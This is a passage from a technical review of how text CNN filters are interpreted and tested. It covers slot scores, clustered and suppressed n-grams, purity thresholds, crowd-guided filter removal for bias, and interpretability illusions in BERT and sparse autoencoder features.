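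Other kinds of networks show a similar gap. *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP* (2018) describes a method that builds artificial inputs step by step to maximise a neuron's activation. These inputs activated the neurons more strongly than the best examples from a large collection of similar text. *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (2021), a survey, explains that searching real text can miss concepts the text doesn't contain, while generated text is often nonsensical and hard to analyse.

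Jacovi and colleagues proposed two reasons why real n-grams fall short of the maximum, and found examples of both. A filter might respond to several patterns, each relying on different positions. Or a position might mainly penalise certain words, in which case a good n-gram only needs to avoid those words.

### Two patterns in one filter

To look for separate patterns, Jacovi and colleagues described each n-gram by its list of slot scores instead of by their sum. They kept the n-grams whose activations passed a threshold for the filter, and grouped them with mean shift, a clustering method that determines the number of groups from the data. One filter came from a network trained on 560,000 Yelp reviews of businesses. Its trigrams fell into two clusters, with 83% in the first and 17% in the second. These are the examples they printed, in order of activation:

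| Trigram | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 | Sum | Cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| was super intriguing | 1.01 | 3.16 | 5.84 | 10.01 | First |
| am so grateful | 2.59 | 3.27 | 4.07 | 9.93 | First |
| overall very worth | 3.84 | 1.86 | 4.22 | 9.92 | First |
| go wrong bringing | 3.97 | 4.12 | 1.81 | 9.90 | Second |
| go wrong pairing | 3.97 | 4.12 | 1.65 | 9.74 | Second |
| also well worth | 1.83 | 3.06 | 4.22 | 9.11 | First |
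| - super compassionate | 0.51 | 3.17 | 5.01 | 8.69 | First |
| a well oiled | 0.75 | 3.06 | 4.84 | 8.65 | First |
| go wrong when | 3.97 | 4.12 | −0.40 | 7.69 | Second |

In the first cluster, most of the activation usually comes from a positive word at the end, and some comes from an intensifier such as "super" in the middle. In the second cluster, most of it comes from "go wrong" in the first two positions, and the third word adds little.

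The filter otherwise responds to praise, and it has learned to score "go wrong" as positive because Yelp reviewers mostly use it in phrases like "can't go wrong" and "won't go wrong", where the negation lies outside the trigram. This works well on Yelp, but in a complaint such as "Things go wrong when the kitchen is busy", the trigram "go wrong when" gets the same 7.69 as it would in a compliment.

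A top-*k* list makes the second pattern easy to miss because it sorts n-grams by the sum of their slot scores. "Overall very worth" and "go wrong bringing" differ by only 0.02 in the sum, so they would be next to each other on the list even though their scores come from different positions. With the trigrams in the table, a top-three list would contain only the first pattern. A top-five list would include two "go wrong" entries, but a reader might dismiss them as noise and could not tell that the pattern accounts for about a sixth of the n-grams above the threshold. In another filter, the second pattern might score slightly lower throughout, and if a few hundred n-grams from the first pattern ranked above it, it would not appear in the top ten.

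Jacovi and colleagues write that filters often respond to several distinct kinds of n-gram, but they show the clusters for only one filter and don't report how many filters respond this way.

### N-grams that a filter suppresses

To find words that a filter penalises, Jacovi and colleagues started from its highest-scoring n-grams and looked for n-grams that differ by one word but fall below the threshold. A filter from an Elec network gave these results:

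| Trigram | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is extremely useful | 2.30 | 3.24 | 3.96 | 9.50 |
| is not useful | 2.30 | −3.40 | 3.96 | 2.86 |
| is extremely limited | 2.30 | 3.24 | −2.80 | 2.74 |
| is surprisingly good | 2.30 | 4.32 | 2.80 | 9.42 |
| is no good | 2.30 | −1.88 | 2.80 | 3.22 |

Replacing "extremely" with "not" lowers the activation by 6.64. Of this drop, 3.24 comes from losing "extremely" and 3.40 is a penalty for "not". A word with a slot score of zero would have left the activation at 6.26. Jacovi and colleagues distinguish n-grams that only lack a high-scoring word from those that a penalty pushes below the threshold. The second kind shows that the filter has learned something about negation. The filter penalises "not" in all three positions, by 2.60 in the first, 3.40 in the second and 2.49 in the third.

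Top-*k* lists leave out these n-grams because their activations are low. Reading the bottom of the ranking doesn't help much either. With the same slot scores, "is not limited" would get 2.30 − 3.40 − 2.80 = −3.90, far below "is not useful". The most informative suppressed n-grams are somewhere in the middle, among thousands of irrelevant ones. The one-word search finds them because it starts from a phrase that the filter responds to strongly.

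A suppressed n-gram such as "is not useful" can still affect the prediction as an accidental n-gram, since its activation of 2.86 is positive. The penalty for "not" applies only within the window, like the penalty for "denies" in the alcohol example.

Based on these results, Jacovi and colleagues recommend describing each filter with more than a single list. The description would give the class the filter supports, its threshold, the top n-grams of each cluster with their slot scores, and the suppressed n-grams closest to them.

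### Units in deeper character-level networks

The slot-score method no longer works once a network has several layers of filters. Na, Choe and colleagues (2019), in *Discovery of Natural Language Concepts in Individual Units of CNNs*, developed a different method for deep networks that read text letter by letter. They applied it to three classification data sets and four translation data sets. A unit here is one filter's output in some layer of the network. Their method has four steps:

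1. Run every training sentence through the network, average the unit's activation over all positions in the sentence, and keep the ten sentences with the highest averages.
2. Split these sentences into candidate "concepts". "John hit the balls" yields the words, phrases such as "the balls" and "hit the balls", and the morphemes "ball" and "s".
3. Repeat each candidate until it is as long as an average training sentence ("the ball the ball the ball ..."), and measure the unit's average activation on this text.
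4. Assign the three candidates with the highest activations to the unit.

The repetition makes short and long candidates comparable, since a long phrase otherwise tends to activate a unit more than a single word does. Na and colleagues also tried deleting each candidate from the top sentences and measuring how much the activation fell, but this favoured long phrases because deleting "hit the ball" also deletes "hit".

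The method always assigns three concepts to a unit, whether or not the unit responds to them in particular. Na and colleagues therefore measured each unit's selectivity:

$$\text{selectivity of unit } u = \frac{\mu_+ - \mu_-}{\max_s a_u(s) - \min_s a_u(s)}$$

Here $a_u(s)$ is the unit's average activation on sentence $s$, and the maximum and minimum are over all training sentences. The mean activation is $\mu_+$ on texts that contain the unit's concepts and $\mu_-$ on training sentences that contain none of them. Dividing by the range makes units with very different activation scales comparable.

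On all seven data sets, average selectivity was highest when the texts for $\mu_+$ consisted of repeated concepts. It was lower for a single instance of each concept and for real sentences containing the concept, and near zero for random sentences. The result for repeated text is partly circular, because the method chose these concepts for their high activations on this kind of text. The result for real sentences is more convincing because it shows that the concepts also matter in ordinary writing.

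Even so, the three concepts may not describe a unit completely. One unit in a translation network got the concepts "legal", "law" and "legislative", but its top sentences include "Animal feed must be safe for animal health", which contains none of them. Na and colleagues classify more than 90% of units as interpretable, but their criterion involves no human readers. It roughly requires that a repeated concept activate the unit at least as strongly as its top real sentences do. One unit failed this test even though its top sentences shared an obvious feature, their many commas. Na and colleagues suggest that their choice of candidate concepts made punctuation hard to detect.

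Na and colleagues considered only morphemes, words and phrases as candidates, so their method was unlikely to return meaningless strings of letters. This helps explain why their results differ from those of Kim and colleagues, whose letter filters generally did not match morphemes.

They also asked why some concepts belong to many units and others to few or none. In the last layer of a network that sorts news stories by topic, the number of units per concept had a correlation of 0.732 with the concept's frequency in the training data and 0.492 with the concept's effect on the loss (the network's error). They measured this effect by replacing the concept with meaningless characters. Squaring the correlations shows that frequency alone would account for about 54% of the variance, and the effect on the loss alone for about 24%.

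A common word is more likely to appear in any ten sentences and become a candidate, so this result does not establish that units mainly learn whatever is common. Frequency and effect on the loss also overlap, because the effect is averaged over all training sentences and replacing a common word changes more of them. Still, the result is a reason for caution with hospital notes, where template headings are among the most frequent phrases.

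### What a coherent list leaves open

An n-gram ranking lists phrases, so readers naturally assume that word order matters. Marzban and Crick (2020), in *Interpreting convolutional networks trained on textual data*, tested how much word order contributes to accuracy. They trained a CNN with two layers of filters on film reviews, copied its first layer into new networks, shuffled the copied weights, and then retrained the other layers. Each of the 32 filters had five slices of weights, one for each word position.

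| First layer | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Trained, unchanged | 83.19% |
| Positions shuffled within each filter | 81.37% |
| Slices shuffled across all filters | 78.45% |
| Random weights | 67.93% |

Shuffling the positions changes which n-grams a filter ranks highest, often completely. Yet it lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points, so the filters' contribution seems to depend much more on which words are close together than on their order. The experiment may understate the importance of order, since Marzban and Crick had removed very common words from the reviews, and the later layers could adapt to the shuffled filters. The large drop in accuracy with random weights shows that the first layer had learned something useful during training. A reader can't tell from a coherent ranking alone how much a filter depends on word order.

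Filters often duplicate each other, so several similar lists are also weaker evidence than they seem. *SHAP values for Explaining CNN-based Text Classification Models* (2020) gives examples from a network trained on Amazon electronics reviews. In a single review, one filter pooled "will not connect" and another pooled "will not", while two others pooled "'m waiting" and "'m waiting for". Counting these as four independent findings would overestimate how much of the review the network had used.

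Kalchbrenner, Jacovi, Na and their colleagues interpreted their lists or examples themselves, knowing what task the network performed. None of them asked independent readers to interpret them, or compared the lists with lists from untrained filters. Their examples show that filters with a recognisable theme exist, but give no reliable estimate of how common such filters are.

### Filters compared with a known blacklist

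In most data sets, nobody knows exactly which phrases determine the labels, so the filters' top phrases can't be checked against them. Ayers, Sanford and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering influential text using convolutional neural networks*, used data that allowed this check. They ran 28,386 posts about COVID from the Chinese social network Weibo through a content-review service from the technology company Baidu. The service returns a censorship probability of exactly 1 only if a post contains an entry from its blacklist, and it also names the entry. The researchers trained a CNN with 16 filters to predict which posts would get a probability of 1, then compared the filters' top phrases with the entries the service had named.

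The network classified 87% of the test posts correctly. Its two filters with the largest output weights matched the two most common entries on the blacklist, "Wuhan virus" and "profiting from national disasters". Ayers and colleagues are confident that a researcher without access to the blacklist could have identified at least five of the most common entries from the filters. A logistic regression on trigrams found three, and the topics from an older method did not clearly match any.

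But none of the filters matched the third, fourth or fifth most common entries, which were "anti-pneumonia", "deputy governor" and "Shinzo Abe". Four filters matched "Wuhan virus", even though training penalized filters with correlated activations. A set of lists may therefore repeat one cause several times and omit others.

The top phrases for the strongest filter also show that a list can accurately reflect which posts a filter responds to and still mislead readers about the rule behind the labels. The phrases are all about the Wuhan Institute of Virology, whose short name in Chinese begins with the same four characters as "Wuhan virus". Those four characters are on the blacklist, but a reader who saw only the phrases would probably guess that the censors were targeting the institute.

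(Ayers and colleagues used embeddings from BERT, a language model that gives a word a different vector depending on the text around it. The same phrase can therefore have different activations in different posts, unlike in the networks described so far. They caution that the context a reader sees in a post may not match what the embeddings encode.)

The second data set, which had no such answer key, consisted of complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The network had to predict whether the company had responded on time. The researchers read the top phrases and gave each filter a label, such as "credit disputes" or "payday loans". They labeled one filter "disputed action / infinitive verb" because its phrases shared both a topic and a grammatical form, and the researchers could not tell from the list which of the two mattered. The network's accuracy was 76%, only slightly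 better than always predicting a timely response, since companies had responded on time to 75% of the complaints in the sample.

To estimate each filter's effect, Ayers and colleagues fitted a linear regression of the outcomes on the pooled activations in complaints they had not used for training. They left out four of the 16 filters because their pooled values hardly varied. For nine of the other 12, the confidence interval included zero, so the data were compatible with no effect. One of the nine was the payday loan filter, even though all its top phrases contain "a pay day loan" and it had the largest output weight of any filter (−0.94). The "credit disputes" filter had an output weight of 0.77 but an estimated effect of only 0.01. Ayers and colleagues recommend using the lists of top phrases to choose phrases for a controlled experiment, in which people evaluate texts that differ only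 in whether they contain the phrase.

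## Experiments that remove weak activations or whole filters

If a filter's phrases matter to a network's predictions, removing the filter or some of its activations should change those predictions. Researchers have tried this on text CNNs in two ways. Jacovi and colleagues set weak pooled values to zero without reading the phrases behind them. In *FIND*, Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni (2020) asked people to read each filter's phrases, then switched off the filters that looked wrong.

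### Purity and the choice of a threshold

Jacovi and colleagues wanted a cut-off for each filter that would separate accidental n-grams from those the filter pooled because it gave them a high score. They first assigned every filter a class, the one for which it has the largest output weight:

$$c_j = \arg\max_k W_{kj}$$

They then ran the network over a set of texts. For each text $i$ they recorded the filter's pooled value $p_j^i$ and whether the class $c^i$ that the network predicted was the same as the filter's class. The purity of a threshold $t$ is the share of matches among the texts whose pooled values reach it:

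$$\text{purity}(j, t) = \frac{\left|\{i : p_j^i \ge t \text{ and } c^i = c_j\}\right|}{\left|\{i : p_j^i \ge t\}\right|}$$

Each filter's threshold is the lowest value that gives a high enough purity. By experiment, they found that 0.75 worked well.

Suppose an alcohol filter belongs to the class "alcohol abuse" in a network with several filters, and eight invented notes give these results:

| Pooled value | Network predicts alcohol abuse | Purity with the threshold at this value |
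|---|---|---|
| 3.6 | yes | 1/1 = 1.00 |
| 3.1 | yes | 2/2 = 1.00 |
| 2.4 | no | 2/3 = 0.67 |
| 1.9 | yes | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| 1.4 | no | 3/5 = 0.60 |
| 1.0 | no | 3/6 = 0.50 |
| 0.6 | yes | 4/7 = 0.57 |
| 0.2 | no | 4/8 = 0.50 |

The threshold is 1.9, so four of the eight pooled values pass. Purity doesn't rise steadily with the threshold (it dips to 0.67 at 2.4), so the rule has to specify the lowest value that qualifies.

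Purity measures how well a filter agrees with the network's own predictions, and its calculation doesn't use the correct diagnosis. If a network wrongly flags every patient whose note contains a certain template sentence, a filter that responds to this sentence can have a purity of 1. High purity is therefore not evidence against a phrase being spurious.

Purity also depends on how often the network predicts each class. In balanced data, a threshold that lets everything through has a purity of about 0.5. But about 88% of the discharge summaries that Gehrmann and colleagues used were negative for alcohol abuse. If a network predicted "no" for these summaries, every filter in the class "no" would have a purity of 0.88 without any threshold, and a target of 0.75 would remove nothing. Jacovi and colleagues point out that in a network with more filters, each filter's class matches the final prediction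 less closely, so the same target discards more n-grams. They recommend choosing the purity level for each model and data set.

### Removing the values below the threshold

To test the thresholds, Jacovi and colleagues replaced ReLU with a function that sets pooled values below the filter's threshold to zero. In a network that classified about 10,000 short film reviews as positive or negative, the function removed about 44% of the pooled values at a purity of 0.75, and accuracy rose slightly. Results on the electronics reviews were similar.

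Unlike purity, accuracy compares predictions with the true labels. This result therefore suggests that the network did not need the weak values, at least when all of them were removed together. The paper does not report what happens when a random 44% of the values are removed instead. That comparison would be useful because text CNNs trained with dropout, like Kim's, can be quite robust to such losses.

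The threshold removed 99.99% of one filter's values, which effectively switched the filter off with no loss in accuracy. Its top-ten list might still have looked sensible, since any filter has ten highest-scoring n-grams. A purity of 0.75 also means little if only a few values pass the threshold, so Jacovi and colleagues propose reporting the share that passes alongside the purity.

They also used the thresholds to shorten explanations of single predictions. One negative review contained the words "did n't work overall a bad product", and the ten filters of a small network each pooled a trigram from it. Only three trigrams passed their thresholds: "sucked was not", "did n't work" and "a bad product". A filter for positive reviews had pooled "work overall a", with slot scores that add up to 3.59. This fell below its threshold, while "sucked was not" passed on another filter with only 2.89.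 (Each filter has its own scale.)

The shorter explanation is easier to read but no longer exact, because it leaves out values that count towards the class scores. In the earlier one-filter example, "Patient denies etoh abuse" had a pooled value of 1.0 and a predicted probability of 0.27. A threshold of 1.9 would set this value to zero and lower the probability to 0.12. The classification stays the same, but it could change for a text nearer the decision boundary. Accuracy over a whole test set can stay the same even when individual predictions change, because some may improve while others get worse.

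### Letting readers switch off filters

The thresholds depend only on numbers, not on human judgment. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues tested whether people can tell from a filter's n-grams that removing the filter would improve the network. Their networks had 30 filters, ten each of widths 2, 3 and 4, and took the first 150 words of each text as input. For each task, they trained three networks from different random starting values and averaged the results.

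The researchers showed each filter as an n-gram cloud, a picture of the n-grams it had pooled from the training texts, with larger type for higher activations. One cloud included "love love", "love my" and "loves his". For each cloud, ten workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, chose the class it seemed to fit. The researchers then compared these answers with the filter's output weights. A filter that picks out praise is suspect if the network counts it as evidence for a negative review, or if the task is to sort products into categories, because people can love any kind of product.

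To disable a filter, they multiplied the output weights by a masking matrix $Q$ of the same shape:

$$P = \text{softmax}\big((W \odot Q)\,p + \beta\big)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means that each weight is multiplied by the entry of $Q$ in the same position. All entries of $Q$ start at 1, and setting the column for filter $j$ to 0 removes that filter's contribution to every class. The researchers then froze the filters and retrained the output layer on the original data. With 12 of 30 filters disabled in a two-class network, retraining can still adjust 38 numbers (two weights for each of the 18 remaining filters and two constants).

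### Do highly rated filters matter more?

In the first experiment, the researchers used little training data so that some filters would be poor. They trained networks on 500 Yelp reviews to recognise praise and complaints, and on 100 Amazon reviews to recognise four product categories. For Yelp, each worker's answer gave a filter a score from −2 to 2, depending on how well the answer agreed with the output weights. They sorted the filters by average score into three groups of ten and disabled the groups in turn.

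The table gives the macro F1 on tens of thousands of test reviews. The F1 score for a class combines the share of the class's members that the network finds with the share of the network's predictions of that class that are correct. Macro F1 averages these scores, giving every class equal weight.

| Disabled filters | Yelp | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.732 | 0.829 |
| Best-rated ten | 0.676 | 0.744 |
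| Middle ten | 0.710 | 0.785 |
| Worst-rated ten | 0.743 | 0.821 |
| Best and middle | 0.599 | 0.556 |
| Best and worst | 0.678 | 0.669 |
| Middle and worst | 0.705 | 0.754 |

The first three removals are a fair comparison because the groups are the same size. Removing the best-rated filters hurt performance most on both tasks, and removing the worst-rated ones hurt it least, so the ratings evidently contain information about which filters are useful. However, the ratings do not measure only how sensible a cloud looks, because the score also depends on the network's weights.

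The evidence that removing bad filters improves a network is much weaker. Removing them raised the Yelp score by 0.011, but the scores of the three networks had a standard deviation of 0.04. On Amazon, removing the worst-rated filters slightly lowered the score. Even those filters had learned something useful, because the network scored 0.556 with the other 20 disabled, while guessing among the four categories would give about 0.25.

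The Yelp networks also lost surprisingly little performance when only the ten best-rated filters remained (0.705 instead of 0.732). Text CNNs often have more filters than they need. In *Self-interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification*, Zhao, Singh and colleagues (2021) trained networks on 20,000 Yelp reviews with between 3 and 50 filters of each width. Performance improved most between 3 and 10 filters and levelled off beyond 20. Because filters often duplicate each other, removing a useful one may reduce performance only slightly.

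Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues repeated the experiment with a recurrent network, which reads a text word by word in both directions. On Yelp, disabling the middle group this time reduced performance more than disabling the best-rated group. They suspect their word clouds did not accurately show what these units respond to. In a one-layer CNN, by contrast, the pooled n-gram fully determines the filter's value.

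### Gender in biographies and in abusive posts

The second experiment used training data with a known bias. One set of networks was trained to distinguish surgeons from nurses by their biographies. Most of the surgeons were men and most of the nurses were women, so a network could rely on gender and misclassify female surgeons and male nurses. The other set was trained to recognise abusive Twitter posts, using data in which texts about women are often labelled as abusive.

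To measure the bias, the researchers compared the overall false-positive rate with the rates for texts that contain male and female words such as "he" or "wife":

$$\text{false-positive gap} = |\text{FPR} - \text{FPR}_{\text{male}}| + |\text{FPR} - \text{FPR}_{\text{female}}|$$

In the biographies, a false positive is a surgeon whom the network classifies as a nurse. The false-negative gap is defined the same way, and both gaps would be zero if the error rates did not depend on gender.

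For each filter, the crowd workers chose one of the two classes or "it could be either". The researchers firmly instructed them not to treat gendered words as a sign of either class. If the majority did not choose the class that the weights favoured, the researchers disabled the filter. A single annotator then applied a stricter rule to the clouds, rejecting every filter whose prominent n-grams included gendered words, even if relevant words also appeared.

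| Task | Who chose | Filters disabled | False-positive gap | False-negative gap | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | Nobody | 0 | 0.250 | 0.338 | 0.950 |
| Biographies | Crowd workers | 11.3 | 0.163 | 0.149 | 0.934 |
| Biographies | One annotator | 12 | 0.118 | 0.085 | 0.933 |
| Abusive posts | Nobody | 0 | 0.232 | 0.212 | 0.783 |
| Abusive posts | Crowd workers | 12 | 0.303 | 0.220 | 0.770 |
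| Abusive posts | One annotator | 18 | 0.205 | 0.184 | 0.743 |

On the biographies, the workers' choices reduced the false-positive gap by about a third and the false-negative gap by more than half, with little loss in F1. But the workers missed many filters that mixed gender with occupation. Most of them judged clouds with phrases such as "his surgical expertise" and "she supervises nursing students" to be relevant, which was partly right, since the phrases do describe occupations. The annotator disabled almost the same number of filters and got considerably smaller gaps, so the extra improvement must come mainly from which filters the annotator chose.

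The workers' choices widened both gaps on the abusive posts. The workers had again kept filters with n-grams that were both abusive and about women, such as "these girls are terrible". The annotator's rule brought the gaps slightly below their original values, but it disabled 18 of the 30 filters and lowered F1 by 0.04. Unlike on the biographies, the smaller gaps were not significantly better than both alternatives.

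Switching off a whole filter cannot separate the useful and harmful words in a mixed n-gram. If a filter gives high scores to "she supervises nursing students", disabling it removes the useful slot score for "nursing" along with the harmful one for "she". Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues acknowledge that the same problem arises when one filter responds to several separate patterns.

### From newsgroups to web pages

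A phrase can also help classify the training data but not other text. The third experiment began with posts from the Christianity and atheism groups in 20 Newsgroups, a collection of online discussions. Many prominent n-grams for atheism contained the names of people who posted there, such as Keith, Gregg and Schneider. The researchers disabled an average of 14.3 filters based on the workers' answers. Macro F1 then fell from 0.853 to 0.828 on other newsgroup posts but rose from 0.731 to 0.799 on web pages about the two subjects.

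The debugged networks look worse on an ordinary test set from the same newsgroups, because the names do help to classify further posts by the same people. The benefit appears only on the web pages, so a test on data from the original source can't show whether disabling a filter was a good idea.

The web pages came from an earlier experiment in *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (2016), where Mechanical Turk workers improved a simpler newsgroup classifier by deleting words. They saw explanations of individual predictions and marked words that seemed irrelevant, and the retrained classifier then went to new workers. Of the roughly 200 words selected on average, 174 were chosen by at least half of the workers. People without machine learning training can evidently agree on many such words.

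The benefit was much smaller where the training data had no obvious flaw. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues trained networks to recognise positive reviews of clothes, and the workers rejected six filters, including one that responded to phrases of the form "my ... year old", as in "my 3 year old son loves this". With those filters removed, macro F1 fell from 0.862 to 0.856 on clothes reviews and rose from 0.695 to 0.701 on music reviews.

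### Removal, refitting and the missing controls

Disabling the filters may not account for all these changes, because the researchers also refitted the output layer each time, which can add to the effect of the removal or undo it. Suppose two filters always have the same pooled value and each has an output weight of 0.5. Disabling one halves their joint contribution, and refitting can restore it by raising the other filter's weight to 1.

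Refitting can also bring a bias back. The training labels for the biographies still correlate with gender after the masking. If a remaining filter responds to "she supervises nursing students", the refitted output layer may give it more weight than before. A similar effect may explain why the gaps grew on the abusive posts, although the experiment did not test this.

Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues don't report three controls that would separate these effects: disabling the filters without refitting, refitting without disabling any, and disabling the same number of random filters before refitting. The random control matters most for the web pages, because any network with half as many filters might rely less on the names of particular people, whichever filters were disabled. The equal-sized groups in the first experiment and the comparison between the workers and the annotator on the biographies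 partly make up for its absence, but the third experiment has nothing comparable.

Xiong, Ni'mah and colleagues (2018), in *Looking Deeper into Deep Learning Model*, had already used random removal as a control for text CNNs. Their framework covers removing filters, and they also applied it to embedding dimensions, which they ranked by how much each contributes to the score of the correct class. On positive Yelp reviews that the network had classified correctly, setting the 150 most relevant dimensions to zero reduced accuracy to 2.1%. Zeroing 150 random dimensions left it at 92.7% in one test and 98.5% in another. These controls show that the drop to 2.1% depended on which dimensions were removed, and the 5.8-point gap between them shows that a single random draw is not enough.

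A later experiment did report removal and retraining separately, although with a language model instead of a text CNN. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) trained a classifier only on biographies of male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted the label perfectly. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break a model's internal values down into many features, few of which are active at once. They read the texts that most activated each of 67 features and judged 55 to be irrelevant to the profession. They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of men and women from both professions:

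| Version | Accuracy for profession | Agreement with gender | Worst accuracy in any group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After removal | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| After removal and retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |

Removing features alone produced about 85% of the total gain in profession accuracy. Retraining raised accuracy further without bringing back the gender shortcut, even though gender still predicted every training label. This suggests that removal can produce most of the gain when the features separate gender from profession well, but it doesn't show how the gains would divide in a text CNN. The researchers could interpret essentially none of the individual neurons they tried. Even removing 55 neurons chosen with the help of the gender labels raised accuracy only to 75.5%.

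Other researchers have since turned this into a test of how well features separate concepts. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) replaced the human judges with an automatic procedure and defined the score

$$S = \frac{A_{\text{removed}} - A_{\text{original}}}{A_{\text{balanced}} - A_{\text{original}}}$$

where $A_{\text{balanced}}$ is the accuracy of a classifier trained on balanced data. In the experiment above, that classifier reached 93.0%, so removal alone would score (88.5 − 61.9)/(93.0 − 61.9) = 0.86. *SAEBench* (2025) includes the same kind of test. Better features can also help human judges. In *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024), more specialised autoencoders raised the worst group's accuracy after removal from 76.0% to 88.5%, without retraining. The comparison with and without retraining also appears in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting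 Large Language Models* (2026).

### When a reader's judgement fails

Readers may also reject filters that are useful. *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?* (Qu, Arguello and Wang, 2024) studied words that help a classifier for an unexpected reason. In Amazon reviews, "problems" predicts a positive rating because of phrases like "without any problems", and "fit" predicts a negative one because buyers of car parts tend to mention the fit only when it is bad. Without help, people guessed the direction of such words correctly 50% of the time, no better than chance. They both guessed correctly and said that the system should use the word as evidence in only 25% of cases, although removing any of these words significantly lowered performance.

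The researchers chose these words because they were confusing, so the figures are not representative of typical features. People did best when they saw how often a word occurred in positive and negative reviews, along with examples or common phrases that contained it. An n-gram cloud shows some of this context, but only what fits in the window, so the Yelp filter that treats "go wrong" as praise would probably look like a mistake to most readers.

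Feedback about performance does not necessarily help people choose which words to remove. Wu, Weld and Heer (2019), in *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning*, asked 25 machine-learning practitioners to judge 56 words each for a film-review classifier. They could see the F1 score on a small development set with and without each word, and they removed about 28 words on average. F1 rose from 0.767 to 0.807 on the development set. On a separate test set it went from 0.774 to 0.763, a difference that was not statistically significant. The crowd workers who judged the n-gram clouds saw no scores, so they could not have overfitted to such feedback.

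*Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models* (Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2021) reviewed 15 studies in which real or simulated people used explanations to correct language-processing models. Only the study with n-gram clouds used a text CNN. The review found no study that had tested which way of updating a model suits which task or type of network, so it was unclear whether disabling filters works better than, for example, deleting suspicious words from the training data and retraining the whole network.

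## Tests of top examples and shortcut detection in other networks

Most current language models are transformers, networks in which the internal values for each word also depend on other words in the text. Researchers often interpret them as they do text CNNs, by listing the inputs that most activate a neuron (one number in a layer's output) or a feature found by a sparse autoencoder. They have put these top examples through harder tests than they have n-gram rankings. Not all the results apply to a one-layer text CNN, where an activation is a sum of slot scores.

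### A different corpus can give a different meaning

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran the language model BERT on 624,712 sentences from four corpora: questions from Quora, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering data set, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. BERT puts a special marker before each sentence, and its final layer represents this marker as 768 numbers. The researchers treated each number as a neuron and read the ten sentences from each corpus that activated it most.

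Neuron 221's top sentences follow a different pattern in each dataset. Those from Quora ask what a song means, which made the neuron seem easy to interpret at first. Those from the question-answering passages report events and begin with a date, and in those from the novels people take things out of pockets and briefcases.

Two annotators read each list of ten sentences to see how common such patterns are. They knew which corpus the sentences came from, but not whether a list contained top examples or a random selection. Some lists came from random directions, which are randomly weighted sums of the 768 numbers.

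| Source of the ten sentences | Lists | Both annotators found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single neurons | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Random directions | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% |

Across the four corpora, the annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron.

BERT gives a sentence the same activation in every corpus, so the lists differ only because the corpora contain different sentences. A linear classifier could tell the corpora apart with high accuracy from the 768 activations alone. The most extreme sentences of one corpus therefore tend to be far from those of another, and each list has its own theme because neighbouring sentences have similar content.

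The same can happen in a one-layer text CNN. A filter's activation is also a projection onto a direction, but of an n-gram's joined embeddings rather than a whole sentence. A filter's top n-grams can have different themes in film reviews and hospital notes, even though an n-gram has the same activation in both. If the activations are printed, a reader can merge the top-ten lists from two corpora and re-sort them to get the exact top ten for both together. In BERT, the activation ranges of two corpora's top tens overlapped in only 38% of comparisons. In the rest, every top example from one corpus scored higher than every top example from the other.

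The result for random directions does not carry over as easily to text CNNs. Whatever uses BERT's final vector can combine its numbers in any proportions, so a single neuron need not be a natural unit. In a text CNN, ReLU and max-pooling act on each filter separately, so the filter's direction determines which n-gram's score is passed on. The random directions were also tested in a trained network, so the 82% is not an estimate for untrained filters.

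Bolukbasi and colleagues did find some directions in BERT that relate consistently to particular words. They divided the sentences of each corpus into five groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether the frequency of a given word rose or fell steadily from group to group. This happened for 27.0% of neuron–word pairs in the novels, but for only 1.9% in all four corpora. By chance, 1.7% of pairs would pass in any one corpus, and fewer than one in ten million would pass in all four if the corpora were independent. A top-ten list from one corpus is therefore a poor way to find these consistent directions. They recommend testing each interpretation on several data sets.

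A corpus can also lack some of the inputs that activate a feature. *From Input to Output* (2026) describes a sparse autoencoder feature that activates on the word "the" in most of its 45 published examples. The researchers tested the whole vocabulary in short template sentences and found 22 tokens (words or parts of words) that activated the feature, none of which occurred in the 45 examples. For a text CNN, this search needs no templates, because the slot scores of every word in the vocabulary are exact. But a rare word, like "crt" in the electronics reviews, can have a high slot score even if the network has learned nothing about it.

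Measures of how interpretable a feature is depend on the corpus too. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, studied a common automatic procedure, in which one language model writes an explanation of a feature from its examples and another tests how well this explanation predicts the feature's activations. They estimated how much of the variance in the scores came from stable differences between features:

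$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

When only the corpus changed, the ICC was between 0.02 and 0.41 for four scoring methods and two models, where values below 0.5 count as poor. Van der Ben and colleagues point out that a feature for programming code may well deserve a different score on Wikipedia, but the scores were also unstable between two collections of general web text. With one method, the two collections' lists of the ten best features overlapped less than random selections would.

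Changing the random draw of examples had similar effects. Ranking n-grams over a whole corpus involves no random draw, so the resulting list does not have this source of noise. Scoring filters on a small sample of n-grams could reintroduce it.

### Testing an interpretation on new text

A reader who calls something an "alcohol filter" predicts that it will respond to phrases about drinking and to little else. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested such predictions for GPT-2 XL, a transformer with 1.5 billion parameters. Bills and colleagues had earlier used GPT-4 to explain about 300,000 of GPT-2 XL's neurons, and Huang and colleagues sampled 300 from the best-scoring 0.6%.

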